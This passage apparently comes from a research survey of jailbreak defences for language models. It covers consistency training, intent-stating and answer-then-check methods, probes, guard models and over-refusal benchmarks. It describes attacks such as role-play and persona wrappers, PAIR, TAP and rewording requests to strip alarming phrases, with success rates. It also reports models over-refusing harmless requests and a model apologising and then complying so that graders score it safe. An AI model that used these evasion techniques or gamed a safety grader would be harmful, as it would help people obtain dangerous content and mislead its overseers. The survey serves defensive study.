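The paper's summaries of the BCT result contradict each other. According to the abstract, the SFT version defends 87% of cases on average, but according to the introduction, the attacker breaks 87%. The detailed results rule out the introduction's version, because the attacker broke 16.9%, 12.0% and 0% of cases, so BCT held in about 90% on average. The paper's discussion of these results gives even lower attack success rates for the two Qwen models, 12% and 4%, which would make BCT look better.

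BCT's perfect score on gpt-oss-20b means little because the training ruined the model, which then scored 3.5% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test where guessing would score far higher. On the two Qwen models, OPCT was clearly more robust than BCT, with confidence intervals that don't overlap. But Qwen3-8B lost 19 points on GPQA and 22 on MATH-500 under OPCT, which is not the "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title.

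The attacker's prompts were new, but its starting examples were role-play and scenario prompts produced by PAIR, the same source as the training pairs. The experiment therefore shows robustness to a persistent search among wrappers like those in training, but doesn't test how OPCT would handle a type left out of training. The three ability tests also contain no wrapped benign requests.

### Stating the request before answering

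Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, trained models to state the plain request, which consistency training does not require. In their method, Intent-FT, the model begins each reply by working out what the user wants, and then answers or refuses.

The training data included 100 wrapped harmful requests from WildJailbreak. DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, was given the plain and wrapped forms of each request and wrote an explanation that led from the wrapped form to the plain one, followed by a safe reply. Another 500 examples each paired an ordinary benign prompt with a statement of its purpose and a helpful answer. The statements did not label prompts as safe or harmful, because a wrong label could lead directly to a needless refusal.

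The table shows attack success before and after this training. The template attack combines a fixed template with an ending, which a search improves in up to 200 attempts.

| Model | PAIR | Template attack | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% → 19% | 90% → 7% | 49% → 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99% → 22% | 99% → 49% | 63% → 6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 98% → 40% | 63% → 0% | 86% → 0% |

Ordinary refusal training on plain requests did nothing against PAIR, which still succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. These success rates make all the methods look somewhat safer than they were, because Yeo and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the judge gave the answer the maximum harm score of 10. After Intent-FT, PAIR succeeded 40% of the time on GPT-4.1-mini, but the average harm score was still 6.5.

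After training, Llama and GPT-4.1-mini over-refused less often than the original models on 250 XSTest questions. In one example, the trained model correctly interpreted a student's wish to "smash" an exam as hoping to do well. But neither XSTest nor the benign training data, which consisted of ordinary reasoning problems, included benign requests in wrappers.

One experiment supports the idea that the stated intent itself helps. Yeo and colleagues took attack prompts that had defeated the original models and added the intent statements that the trained models had written for those prompts. The original Llama and GPT-4.1-mini models then resisted most of the attacks, though Qwen improved much less. But a version of Llama that learned to state intent only from benign examples remained easy to attack. Adding about 60 wrapped harmful examples to the training was enough for strong protection.

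### Drafting an answer before checking it

A model that tries to state the request can miss it if the wrapper is clever enough. Answer-Then-Check, from *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), has the model look for harm in its planned answer instead. The model first summarizes the answer it would give in one to five sentences. It then checks the summary against safety policies before writing the reply the user sees.

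To make the training data, Cao and colleagues had an uncensored model answer the harmful requests and a standard model answer the benign ones. The standard model also summarized all the answers, and a third model wrote the safety checks. The set of about 80,000 examples includes harmful and benign prompts, both with and without the wrapper. Of these, 22,763 are wrapped harmful prompts and 29,072 are wrapped benign ones.

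They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on WildJailbreak, which supplied most of their prompts. These are results for Llama-3.1-8B, with Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, as the judge of attack success:

| Training | PAIR | TAP | XSTest: refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 57.5% | 6.4% |
| WildJailbreak answers | 67.1% | 39.6% | 5.2% |
| Answer-Then-Check, SFT | 30.4% | 15.0% | 2.8% |
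| Answer-Then-Check, reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The training data included PAIR prompts but not TAP prompts, so the improvement extended to a new attack, though a similar one. The SFT version refused only 0.8% of wrapped benign prompts, compared with 3.6% for the model trained on WildJailbreak answers. Among the methods in this section, it offers the best evidence that a model can resist wrapped harmful requests and still answer harmless ones in similar wrappers.

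The results here also depend on the judge. PAIR succeeded against the SFT version 9.9% of the time according to HarmBench's classifier, rather than 30.4%. The reinforcement learning version was trained with Llama Guard as its grader, which might have inflated its score, but it did just as well according to HarmBench's classifier.

The format of the answers seems to account for part of the gain. When Cao and colleagues used only prompts from WildJailbreak, 63,000 examples in their format still gave better protection against several attacks than the full 262,000 with ordinary answers. Wang and colleagues similarly found that reasoned refusals carried over to wrappers better than short ones. The evidence that drafting an answer works better than other kinds of reasoning is less clear. The SFT version of Cao and colleagues' method blocked 93.3% of prompts from two attacks, while their imitation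 of deliberative alignment, in which a model reasons about written safety rules, blocked 90.0%.

Drafting made a Qwen model take a third longer on mathematics problems, although a variant that skips the check on ordinary questions removed most of the delay. The draft can also contain the information that the model is supposed to withhold, so the provider has to hide the draft from the user.

The reinforcement learning version reduces this risk by rewarding safe drafts as well as safe replies. But drafting was supposed to help because a harmful draft exposes a disguised request. If the draft is already safe, the model must have reacted to either the request or the wrapper before the check began.

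Attack success rates from the two papers don't show whether Intent-FT or Answer-Then-Check is safer. The papers used different requests and different thresholds for harm, and Answer-Then-Check had more than a hundred times as much training data. However, Cao and colleagues found that 500 examples worked nearly as well as the full Answer-Then-Check set, so both approaches may need little data.

### Errors on the plain prompt

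Consistency training carries a model's errors on plain prompts over to wrapped ones, including both harmful answers and needless refusals. Irpan and colleagues kept harmful answers from spreading by discarding any harmful request that the model answered without a wrapper, but this did not correct the model's errors on plain prompts.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained 108 models to misbehave in known ways and then applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT. The methods generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, but they more often increased sycophancy, which fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. The four kinds of misbehaviour did not include jailbreaking, and Africa and Mani attribute much of the overall effect to fine-tuning on text the models had generated rather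 than to the pressure to be consistent. Even so, a developer can't assume that making a model more consistent will make it safer.

Behaviour that is right for one kind of training pair can also be wrong elsewhere. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to teach Gemma 3 27B to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. The training worked, but attack success on ClearHarm rose from 49% to 87%. They suggest that the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, even with harmful requests it should refuse.

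### Text that the model should not ignore

Training on the pairs teaches a model to ignore whatever differs between the two prompts, although legitimate context should sometimes change the answer. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might generalize too far and also ignore useful information.

A jailbreak often tells the model how to write its reply, for example by forbidding apologies. A model trained to ignore such instructions may also start to ignore harmless ones, such as a request for three paragraphs or no commas. This may have happened to Qwen3-4B in Han and colleagues' experiment. Its score for following exact instructions fell from 84.3% to 68.4% under OPCT and to 45.3% under BCT, while its science and mathematics scores hardly changed. General damage from fine-tuning could also lower the instruction-following score, but it would probably have lowered the other two as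 well.

### Disguises with no removable part

The methods differ in how closely the two prompts have to match. ACT needs both prompts to end with the same text, which may not be the case after a cipher or a thorough rewrite. It also has trouble when the attacker supplies the first words of a harmful answer in the model's reply instead of adding text to the prompt. When Gautam and colleagues tested such attacks, BCT reduced the added harm to zero, while ACT and the other activation methods had no useful training signal.

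BCT and OPCT need only a plain and a disguised version of the same request, so a developer could in principle use a ciphered request as the disguised version. But Han and colleagues included no ciphers in their pairs, and Yeo and colleagues left a cipher attack out of their tests because it succeeded less than half the time even on undefended models.

Rewrites are harder because someone has to decide whether the two prompts ask for the same thing. Han and colleagues describe the plain request as a part of the disguised prompt, which would make the wrapper easy to remove, but their examples don't fit that description. In one, the plain prompt asks for a tutorial on making and selling counterfeit goods. The disguised version asks how a character in a novel would do it, and shares almost no wording with the plain one. A novelist could use a chapter that conveys the character's desperation without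 giving a workable method. Training the model to treat the two prompts as equivalent teaches it to refuse that chapter too.

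## Tests that separate harmful content from suspicious form

When a model refuses to write a phishing email for a film script, it may be reacting to the email, to words such as "steal" and "password", or to the film script. The number of jailbreaks it refuses doesn't show which. Adding a term to the toy rule makes the problem clearer. Let *v* be 1 if the request contains alarming words and 0 if not, with its own weight *d*:

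$$a \cdot h + b \cdot w + d \cdot v > c$$

If every harmful request in the training data contains alarming words and no harmless one does, *v* always equals *h*, and training can determine only the sum *a* + *d*. A model with *a* = 3 and *d* = 0 then makes the same decisions on those data as a model with *a* = 0 and *d* = 3, although only the first responds to harm.

To find out which cue a model uses, a tester has to change one cue and keep the others fixed. Here is how three simple models would respond, each with a weight of 3 on a single cue and a threshold of 1.5:

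| Request | Reacts to harm | Reacts to words | Reacts to wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email, blunt wording, in a film script | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Phishing email, mild wording, plain | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| Phishing-awareness notice, plain | Answers | Refuses | Answers |
| Birthday invitation, in a film script | Answers | Answers | Refuses |

The first row is an ordinary jailbreak test, and all three models pass it. Each of the other rows exposes at least one of the two shortcuts. The last row uses a birthday invitation because a model that refused the awareness notice in a film script could be reacting to either the notice's words or the wrapper. To use the notice there, a tester would first need to check that the model answers it without the wrapper.

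Matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests are hard to write. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) puts each harmful request and a harmless counterpart in the same position inside four wrappers, such as an academic threat analysis or a red-team exercise. The counterpart keeps the topic and requested format but drops the harmful aim. One counterpart turned out to be harmful, and another was malformed. Removing both pairs changed no result by more than 0.81 percentage points, but nobody independently checked the rest.

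### A detector that reacted to the wrapper

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) applies the test in the last row to a harm detector. The detector is a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's activations. When it flags a prompt as harmful, a separate mechanism pushes the model towards refusing.

The detector was first trained on plain prompts to distinguish harmful requests from harmless questions that sound dangerous. On Falcon-Mamba-7B, a model without the attention mechanism most language models use, it did not flag the plain harmless questions. It flagged 78% of such questions when they were placed inside a jailbreak template, so the wrapper must have caused the difference.

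They then added harmful and harmless wrapped prompts to the training data, labelling the harmless ones as harmless. False alarms on harmless wrapped prompts fell to 0%, and the detector still caught every harmful prompt, with or without the wrapper. They repeated the test on four other models. One, Zamba2, combines attention layers with the kind used in Falcon-Mamba, so they tried a detector on each type of layer.

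| Model | Wrapped benign flagged, plain training | Wrapped benign flagged, wrapped prompts added |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 78% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 0% |
| RWKV-6 | 0% | 0% |
| Zamba2, attention layers | 100% | 0% |
| Zamba2, Mamba layers | 100% | 100% |

The retraining reduced false alarms but barely changed attack success, which went from 15% to 14% on Mistral and from 1% to 0% on Llama, because the original detectors already caught every wrapped harmful prompt. A developer who measured only attack success would have seen no reason to retrain, even though the original detectors on those two models flagged every harmless request in the template.

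The original detector was trained on prompts without wrappers, so its training data did not link wrappers to harm. Plain prompts leave *b* in the toy rule undetermined, and here it was positive for most of the models. The template's text may have resembled the harmful examples more than the harmless ones.

The failure on Zamba2's Mamba layers shows that better data can't always fix the problem. A simple probe can only use distinctions that are easy to read from the activations, and there a jailbreak template seems to look much like harmful content. The successful repairs were tested on new prompts, but these apparently used the same kind of template as the training prompts, so the 0% doesn't show how the detectors would treat harmless requests in a kind of wrapper they weren't trained on.

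RWKV-6's detector flagged every harmful request in plain form, but none when Bosco and Srinivasan put the requests inside a persona wrapper. A detector trained on Llama's activations and mapped onto RWKV-6's missed the wrapped requests too. Yet RWKV-6 seems to be the best case in the table, since the template didn't affect its detector even without special training. Testing harmless requests in one template is therefore weak evidence about other wrappers, and a tester needs both harmful and harmless requests in each wrapper.

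### What XSTest measures

XSTest, the over-refusal test in many of the experiments above, contains harmless questions with alarming words and, for contrast, harmful ones. The over-refusal score comes from the harmless questions, of which there are 250 according to Liu and colleagues. A model that refuses many of them is probably reacting to vocabulary, or has become too cautious in general.

XSTest can't show whether a model relies on wrappers, because its questions don't have any. In an extreme example, Zamba2's original detectors flagged every wrapped benign prompt but none of 100 plain questions of the XSTest type, and the model refused 3% of the plain questions both with and without the defence. The model from *WildTeaming at Scale* trained only on wrapped harmful prompts had the same problem.

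A good XSTest score is also weak evidence when the training data include similar questions, a limitation Bosco and Srinivasan acknowledge in their own results. Their Falcon-Mamba detector gave false alarms on 21% of the prompts in OR-Bench-hard, another collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. The detector may have learned to ignore the kinds of alarming questions found in XSTest, but not alarming words in general.

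A model that relies on suspicious words to detect harm may refuse harmless requests that contain them and answer harmful requests that don't. XSTest's harmless questions test only for the first error.

### Harmful requests without the alarming words

Golchin and Wetter (2026) tested that other side in *Intent Laundering*. They first examined the wording of HarmBench and AdvBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests. Both repeat openly incriminating phrases, such as "without getting caught", which the researchers argue real attackers would rarely write.

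Many of AdvBench's 520 requests are also nearly the same. On an automatic measure of similarity with a fairly loose threshold, about 89% of them had a near-duplicate, compared with just over 6% of a sample of 520 school mathematics problems and about 16% of HarmBench's requests. A model can therefore refuse hundreds of AdvBench requests after learning to recognize far fewer phrases and aims.

Golchin and Wetter removed most of the duplicates and had a language model reword the remaining requests to remove the incriminating phrases while keeping each request's aim. They did the same with StrongREJECT, a third collection that they had not used to design the method. The table shows average attack success rates across ten models.

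| Collection | Original wording | Reworded once |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.9% | 87.5% |
| HarmBench | 10.6% | 79.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.5% | 88.1% |

Success rates rose sharply on every model. On AdvBench, they rose from 1.9% to 82.6% on Gemini 3 Pro and from 2.4% to 79.7% on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Newer models have since replaced both, but neither was known for weak safety training.

Golchin and Wetter conclude that the incriminating phrases caused the refusals more than the malicious intent did. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the rewording often changed a request's setting as well as its vocabulary. A new setting can work like a fictional wrapper, so *v* and *w* may have changed together. A cleaner test would change the words and the setting separately.

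Rewording can also make a request less harmful, in which case answering it might be right. The researchers guarded against this by counting an answer as a success only if it was both unsafe and usable in the real world with reasonable adjustments. Nearly all the unsafe answers met the second condition. But GPT-5.1 judged the answers and had also written the reworded requests. Answers to the original requests did not have to pass the usability check, though that would make the increase look smaller.

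Even if vocabulary explains only part of the increase, the result affects how to interpret other experiments. Zhang and colleagues both trained and tested their models on HarmBench requests, so a model could do well partly by learning HarmBench's typical phrases. R2D2 fits this pattern, since it stopped most templates that left the request's wording intact but few attacks that reworded it.

### Harmless requests with the alarming words

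Liu and colleagues ran the opposite test, keeping key words and changing the intent. For each of 150 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, they identified the words that most affected the refusal and had GPT-4o write a harmless request containing them. They then tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on these requests. The model had gone through ordinary safety training by reinforcement learning.

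The model resisted 98.67% of the harmful prompts, but it also refused or added needless warnings to 94.67% of the harmless ones. The gap is only four points, so the model hardly distinguished between the two sets. It still solved 91.8% of a set of mathematics problems, so it had not learned to refuse everything. But the test did not include everyday requests without alarming words, so it is unclear how much of the 94.67% was general caution.

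A model's activations can contain a distinction that does not affect its behaviour. Bosco and Srinivasan built harmful and harmless prompts from the same sentence templates, matched for length and wording. A classifier that used only surface features ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 54% of the time, close to guessing. A probe on Falcon-Mamba's activations did so 99% of the time. When they left the hardest category of prompts out of the probe's training, it scored only 78% on that category, so it generalised imperfectly to new kinds of harm.

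### How the shortcuts develop during training

Liu and colleagues divide the surface cues in a prompt into lexical cues, which are alarming words, and formatting cues, which are the markers that chat software places around each message to show who is speaking. Though distinct from jailbreak wrappers, these markers raise a similar problem, because a model can learn to refuse only when they are present.

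The researchers followed both cues through a run of reinforcement learning and described three phases:

1. In the first 40 steps, the reward rose quickly, and safety came to depend more on the chat markers.
2. From step 40 to step 100, that dependence weakened, but the model refused more and more harmless requests with alarming words.
3. After step 100, the reward levelled off near its maximum and the model learned little more.

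The third phase follows from how the training algorithm, GRPO, works. For each prompt, the model writes several answers, four in this case, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward *r* with the average for the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r) + \epsilon}$$

Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and answers with a negative *A* less likely. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. If all four answers to a harmful prompt are refusals with full reward, every *A* is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The same loss of signal occurs in the simplified model, and harmless requests with the same words restore the signal.

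The rise in over-refusal during the middle phase is harder to interpret. The model could have been learning to react to alarming words, as Liu and colleagues suggest, or becoming more cautious about everything. The low score on the paired test makes the first explanation plausible, but the training curves alone don't establish it.

### Removing one shortcut at a time

Liu and colleagues' remedy, also called DeShortcut-Align, deals with the two cues separately. For the lexical cue, the method hides each word of a harmful request in turn and measures how much the probability of refusal changes. GPT-4o then writes a harmless request that uses the most influential words, and training rewards the model for answering it.

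For the formatting cue, the method blocks the model from attending to the chat markers and trains it to give the same safe answer without them. This is a form of consistency training, with the markers in place of the wrapper.

The researchers tested each part separately. The columns below show averages over three sets of harmful prompts, the drop in safety without the chat markers, and averages over three sets of harmless prompts that sound alarming.

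| Training | Harmful prompts resisted | Drop without chat markers | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 99.9% | 6.5 points | 74.3% |
| With harmless requests added | 98.4% | 12.9 points | 28.7% |
| With formatting consistency | 99.3% | 2.6 points | 70.0% |
| With both | 97.1% | 3.6 points | 31.0% |

Each part of the training mainly fixed the shortcut it targeted. Training for consistent behaviour across formats left the model almost as sensitive to alarming words as before. Together, the two parts greatly reduced over-refusal and roughly halved the formatting effect, but they also lowered resistance to harmful prompts by about three points.

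In the paired test, the full method widened the gap between harmful and harmless prompts from 4 points to 65. The model still resisted 98.00% of the harmful prompts but now refused only 32.67% of the harmless ones. The second figure may somewhat overstate the improvement, because the same procedure wrote the harmless requests for both training and testing. On XSTest, which came from a different source, refusals fell from 70% to 29%.

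Average resistance to PAIR, TAP and GCG also rose, from 92.7% to 97.7%. Liu and colleagues take this to confirm that the model now responds to intent and has not switched to another surface cue. But all three attacks contain only harmful requests, so a model that reacted to the attacks' style would also do well. Their experiment included no wrapped benign requests designed to detect such a model.

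### Guards that treat an apology as proof of safety

Targeting the answer also lets guard models take a shortcut, because their training data links refusal phrases to the label "unharmful". *When Refusal Looks Safe* found that all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in WildGuardMix had this label, as did all but 114 of the 19,750 refusals in another training set, GR-Train.

To measure the effect on guards, the researchers kept the harmful answer fixed and added one sentence at the beginning. They tried three refusal sentences and three neutral ones, such as a fact about geography. For each set of three, the table shows the share of 282 harmful answers for which at least one sentence changed the guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful.

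| Guard model | Training data | Refusal sentence added | Neutral sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Neutral sentences had much less effect on the first three guards, so the refusal itself must have misled them. The effect also grew as the sentence expressed a more complete refusal. The type of sentence barely affected the last two guards. Their data comes from Aegis2, which includes 5,200 additional safe answers. Many of these explain a danger or suggest an alternative instead of refusing, so an apology is a less reliable sign of safety in this data. The comparison supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the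 guards differ in other ways too.

The researchers weakened the shortcut without retraining the whole guard. In each network, they switched off the attention heads and neurons that contributed most to the error, between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total. Across seven guards, the average rate of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The guards with a separate output for refusals still recognized genuine refusals about as well as before, so a guard can detect an apology without classifying the rest of the answer as safe because of it.

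When training rewards safe answers, a model can earn a good safety score by apologizing and then helping anyway if the grader treats the apology as a refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan found such answers when they let their defended Falcon-Mamba write 256 tokens instead of 64. The model again began to drift from a disclaimer into compliance, though much of the longer text was incoherent.

### Matching the test to the training

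Training on harmful requests can teach a model to react to alarming words, since those words often distinguish the harmful examples from the ordinary ones. Evaluators can test for this with harmless requests that use the same words and harmful requests in mild language. Training on wrapped harmful requests can instead teach the model to react to the wrapper. Evaluators can test for that with harmless requests in the same wrapper, which WildJailbreak also supplies as training data, and with the same harmful requests unwrapped.

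A developer should run all of these tests after each change to the training data, because removing one shortcut can strengthen another, as happened with the chat markers. The test pairs should also come from a different source than the training pairs. Otherwise, a model can pass by learning how one generator writes its harmless examples.

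## Do different disguises exploit the same weakness?

A role-play frame, a fake research project and a string of gibberish look very different, but they might all work by changing the same thing inside a model. If so, training a model to resist one should also help it resist the others, including wrappers nobody has invented yet. If each works in its own way, developers have to deal with them one at a time. The attacks could also share only part of their effect.

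Training experiments alone can't show whether different disguises exploit the same weakness. When protection fails to carry over, as it did from WildJailbreak's wrappers to the DAN templates, the attacks may work differently, or the model may have learned a shortcut that works only on the training wrappers. Two groups have therefore studied what attacks do to a model's activations, and they reached opposite conclusions using overlapping sets of attacks.

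### Using one attack's effect to block another

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, measured how each type of attack shifts a model's activations. They ran 282 harmful requests through the model with and without a given disguise, recorded the activations *h* at the end of the prompt in a middle layer, and averaged the differences:

$$v_j = \text{average of } \big( h(\text{request in disguise } j) - h(\text{plain request}) \big)$$

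Both prompts in each pair contain the same request, so its topic should largely cancel out, leaving a "jailbreak vector" for that disguise.

The researchers then took 20 successful prompts of each attack type and subtracted one of the vectors from the model's activations at every token. Without this change, the attack success rate would be 100%. If two attacks had nothing in common, subtracting one attack's vector should do little to stop the other. The table shows average attack success rates over all combinations of vectors and attacks. For the middle column, the researchers first removed the part of each vector related to harm.

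| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Same vectors without the harm part | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |

Ball and colleagues found that vectors from one attack blocked nearly all the others. Even the vector for GCG's gibberish suffixes cut the attacks' success rate to zero on the three models where they tried it, although most of those attacks were readable stories, personas or style instructions. Adding a jailbreak vector to a plain harmful request also made the model more likely to answer it, so the vectors seem to capture at least part of what makes the attacks work.

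These four models are old and easy to attack. The researchers repeated the test on three Llama models, but so few attacks worked on them that each test had at most 50 prompts. The vectors again stopped nearly all attacks on Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. On Llama 3.2 3B, between 9% and 18% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 57% with a random vector.

A random vector may be too easy a comparison. In the first version of the paper, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) also tried a vector made by translating harmful requests into Italian. Translation worked as an attack on Vicuna 13B only 3.7% of the time, so they treated its vector as another source of noise. But averaging their results over the twelve attack types gives an attack success rate of about 38% after subtracting the Italian vector, compared with 79% after subtracting the random one. Subtracting the effect of almost any change to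 a harmful request may push the model back towards refusal, its response to the plain version. The vectors from effective attacks still lowered the success rate more, so this can't explain the whole result.

The intervention also lowered Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by as much as 16 percentage points, so some of Qwen's near-perfect resistance could come from damage to the model. The drop was at most 2.8 points on the Vicuna and MPT models. The first version of the paper reported that Vicuna 13B still answered harmless questions after the intervention, but those questions had no wrappers.

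### Lower perceived harm, but no simple link to success

Ball and colleagues then looked for what the attacks have in common. They had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with most of the same words, then averaged the difference in activations between the two versions to get a direction for harmfulness. Effective attacks made the activations at the end of the prompt point less strongly in this direction. The researchers describe this as a drop in the model's perception of harm.

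How much an attack reduced the harm signal did not predict how often it succeeded. Hiding the request among unrelated writing tasks reduced the signal the most, but one such attack succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. On Qwen, a persona attack succeeded about 96% of the time even though it reduced the signal by a fairly small amount. A reduction past a certain threshold may be enough for a model to answer, or the persona may also push the model to follow instructions, as the competing objectives explanation would predict.

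To test how much of the overlap between attacks comes from harmfulness, the researchers removed the harmfulness direction from each jailbreak vector and repeated the intervention. The middle column of the table shows the results. On both Vicuna models, the vectors lost about 70% of their advantage over a random vector. On Qwen they lost about half, and on MPT only 3%. Reduced harmfulness therefore seems to be a large part of what the attacks share on some models, but the attacks on MPT must have something else in common.

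Ball and colleagues acknowledge that removing one direction may leave other information about harm in the vectors. The harmfulness direction may also contain information about the coming refusal. This is possible because harm and refusal can have separate directions, and the researchers measured at a point where a model may already be preparing its reply.

### Probes that fail on unseen attacks

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tried to predict whether an attack would work before the model wrote anything. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and built a data set of 10,800 attempts, which probably includes the plain requests. They ran these on five open models and trained probes on the activations at the end of each prompt. Some probes were linear and could only add up weighted activations, while others were small neural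 networks that could learn more complicated patterns.

When the test included the same attack methods as the training, the probes correctly predicted an attack's success or failure more than 80% of the time on two Llama models and one Mistral model, and at least 70% of the time on Gemma and Qwen. Guessing would have been right about half the time, because the data contained equal numbers of successes and failures.

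The researchers then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful attacks and tested them on the tenth, repeating this for each attack. Mean accuracy was usually below 70%, and many probes did worse than chance. Probes on the Mistral model, which Kirch and colleagues describe as having no safety fine-tuning, transferred consistently better. The researchers concluded that different attacks rely on distinct features, and rejected the suggestion by Ball's team and others that all attacks might share one feature.

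They also used the probes to change the models' behaviour. They added a linear probe's weights to the activations or subtracted them, as with a jailbreak vector. For a neural probe, they repeatedly adjusted the activations to move its prediction towards success or failure. They limited the strength of each change so that MMLU scores stayed about the same. On 100 plain harmful requests, using a neural probe to steer towards success nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers, and steering towards failure protected the models at least as well as a simple round of safety fine-tuning. Linear probes had weaker effects.

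The neural probes had therefore detected something that affects compliance. But the researchers trained these probes on all the attack types together, so the interventions don't show whether a probe trained only on personas could block a fictional frame. The results do hint at a shared weakness, because probes trained largely on disguised requests also changed how the models answered plain ones.

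### Why the two results differ

The experiments measured different things. Ball's team tested whether undoing the effect of one attack stops another, which can work even if the attacks share only part of their effect. Kirch's team tested whether a classifier trained on some attacks can predict whether another will succeed. That works only if the classifier has learned the part the attacks share.

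An example with invented numbers shows how both results could hold for the same model. Each prompt is described by three numbers. The first is the model's tendency to refuse, and the model answers when this number falls below zero. The second changes only in prompts that use a persona, and the third only in prompts that use a fictional setting.

| Prompt | Refusal tendency | Persona | Fiction | Response |
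|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 2 | 0 | 0 | Refuses |
| In a persona wrapper | −1 | 3 | 0 | Answers |
| In a fictional wrapper | −1 | 0 | 3 | Answers |
| In a fictional wrapper, persona vector subtracted | 2 | −3 | 3 | Refuses |

The persona wrapper changes the plain request by (−3, 3, 0), so subtracting this change from the fictional prompt restores the refusal. The two wrappers' vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5, close to the averages of 0.49 to 0.66 that Ball and colleagues found on their four main models. Subtracting either wrapper's vector can therefore block the other wrapper's attack even when the two vectors are only moderately similar.

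If personas usually succeed in a probe's training data and most other attacks fail, the probe can do well by predicting success when the second number is high. It would then wrongly predict that the fictional wrapper fails, because that wrapper's second number is zero, although the first number would have given the right answer.

This could easily have happened to Kirch's probes. Success rates varied widely between methods. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the median was 4% and the highest was 40%. The researchers apparently balanced successes and failures overall but not within each method, so most of the successes would have come from a few methods. A probe could then reach high accuracy largely by recognizing those methods, and would do badly on new ones. The Mistral model fits this explanation. Attacks on it had a median success rate of 26%, so recognizing the method would have been less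 useful and the probe would have been more likely to learn something general.

The choice of models may also matter. Ball's main experiments used models that are easy to break, and Kirch's probes transferred best on a model without safety training. On such models, different attacks may only need to remove the same weak barrier. Both studies also included Llama 3.2 3B. Jailbreak vectors were least effective on that model, and Kirch's probes did not transfer reliably on it either. This suggests that the model has some effect, but Ball's team could use only three attack types on it.

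The choice of attacks explains less of the difference between the two studies' results. Both teams drew heavily on the attacks from *Jailbroken*, and several persona and style attacks that worked well in one study also appear in the other. Ball's team left out Base64 and a letter-shifting cipher, and built vectors only for attacks that often succeeded, so their evidence mainly concerns readable wrappers. But Kirch's probes also failed on some of the most successful attacks when those were held out of training, and on most of the models these were probably wrappers too.

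The difference in method therefore seems the most likely explanation. A direct way to check would be to train probes on data with equal numbers of successes and failures for each attack, then test them on new attacks in the models that Ball's team used. If the probes still failed, the case for a shared weakness would be much less convincing. Kirch and colleagues say that their results rule out only a universal feature simple enough for their probes to find, so a more complex one could still exist.

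For wrapper training, Kirch's result may be the better guide even if the attacks share a weakness. Fine-tuning on wrapped requests is more like training a probe than subtracting a vector, since the model has to learn from examples which features matter. If the style of the training wrappers predicts the right answer, the model can rely on that style instead of what the attacks have in common. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* found that broader coverage of attack skills helped more than extra data, which fits this explanation because broader coverage would make any single style a less reliable cue.

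### Why attacks spread from one model to another

An attack written for one model often works on others. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied when this happens. They combined 33 attack types with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from each of 20 open models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave.

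They defined an attack's strength on a model as the average of its ten scores, and its success as the highest. The two can differ greatly. For nearly one in five prompts, the ten scores included both a 0 and a 1, so researchers who collect only one answer can easily misjudge an attack.

To measure how similar two models are, they used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in model A, did the same in model B, and compared the resulting lists of pairs:

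$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{pairs that appear in both lists}}{\text{pairs that appear in at least one list}}$$

The more similar two models were, the better an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Transfer varied among dissimilar pairs, but no highly similar pair showed weak transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

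Similar models often come from the same company and may share training data, so the correlation doesn't show that similarity causes transfer. Angell and colleagues therefore made models more similar on purpose. They trained a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers to 52,000 prompts, all of them harmless, and added 5,120 of the student's own refusals so that it would not lose its safety training.

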